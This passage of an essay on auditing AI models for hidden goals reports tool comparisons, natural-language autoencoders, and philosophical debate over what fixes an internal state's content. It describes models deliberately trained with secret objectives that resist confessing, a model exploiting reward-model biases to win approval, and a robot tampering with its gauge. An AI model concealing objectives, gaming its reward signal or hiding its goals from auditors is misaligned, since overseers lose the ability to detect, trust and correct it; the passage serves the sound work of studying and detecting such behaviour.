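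The best tool in the 56-model test had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, without examining the target's internal states. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 per cent on the group that was easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models trained more strongly against confessing. One tool, meant to make models more honest, led them to admit to faults they didn't have. Internal evidence did sometimes help a great deal. In one group of audits, the investigator found a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation, and in 14 of 16 with a tool that described activations in words.

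*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares the activations of a model that has had extra training with those of the original model. The method recovered the aim of the extra training even though the model generated no tokens, and the most informative activations came from before the user's prompt. The tools' findings are therefore not merely a summary of the model's own answers. In all these audits, however, researchers deliberately gave the model its objective, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such objectives may be easier to detect than ones that arise unplanned.

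### From finding a state to saying what it is about

The audits support the claim that goal-related states exist and can help predict behaviour. Trusting a tool's descriptions of those states is a further step. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the autoencoder's training rewards descriptions for picking out the right activation, not for being true. Suppose a description reads, "This state responds to words like 'sorry', and the model is deciding to soften bad news." The second copy may need only the first half to rebuild the activation. If the second half were changed to "the model is estimating the reader's social class", the score would fall only to the extent that the new words made the rebuilt activation less accurate.

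Šekrst and Geld compare this to a point Kripke made. People once used a stick in Paris to fix which length "one metre" referred to, but pointing to the stick did not explain what a metre was. Similarly, a description can lead an engineer to the right state in the water robot but still be wrong about what that state does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves found many false details in the tool's descriptions. They advise looking for recurring themes and checking them by other methods.

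The best check is to change the internal state and see what happens. In an earlier study that Šekrst and Geld describe, a model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers replaced an internal feature for Texas with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". An engineer could test the water robot in the same way. If it has separate internal estimates of the gauge reading and the amount of liquid in the tank, the engineer could raise only the first. If the pump then stopped, the robot would seem to be pursuing the gauge reading. Internal evidence can therefore help distinguish the appearance reading of a goal from the kind and role readings, which behaviour in training did not do.

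Internal states alone can't show whether a robot's goal is about H2O or XYZ if the robot has no way to tell them apart. The robots from the two laboratories would respond identically to every possible intervention, so any method that uses only internal evidence must assign them the same goal. If one goal is about H2O and the other about XYZ, a method that specifies a liquid is wrong about at least one of them. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes the externalist view of people similarly: someone could know everything about the computations in a speaker's head and still be far from knowing what the speaker's words meant.

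An internalist would reject the premise that the robots' goals differ, and no audit could settle that dispute. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) treats what fixes the content of an internal state as an open question for the field. An auditor can ignore the dispute when checking whether a robot will tamper with its gauge, but not when certifying that the robot wants the same liquid as its owners.

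The model with the secret objective raises a more ordinary version of the problem. An audit counted as successful if it established that the model knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon, but that knowledge is compatible with three different goals. The model might want to do the things on the invented study's list, to please reward models in general, or to get a high score from the particular reward model that trained it. An auditor could test the first by telling the model that the study was mistaken and that reward models dislike chocolate. If the model then stopped adding chocolate to its recipes, it would probably be seeking approval rather than trying to follow the list. If further tests suggested that it wanted approval from "the reward model that trained me", the auditor would still have to look up which reward model that was.
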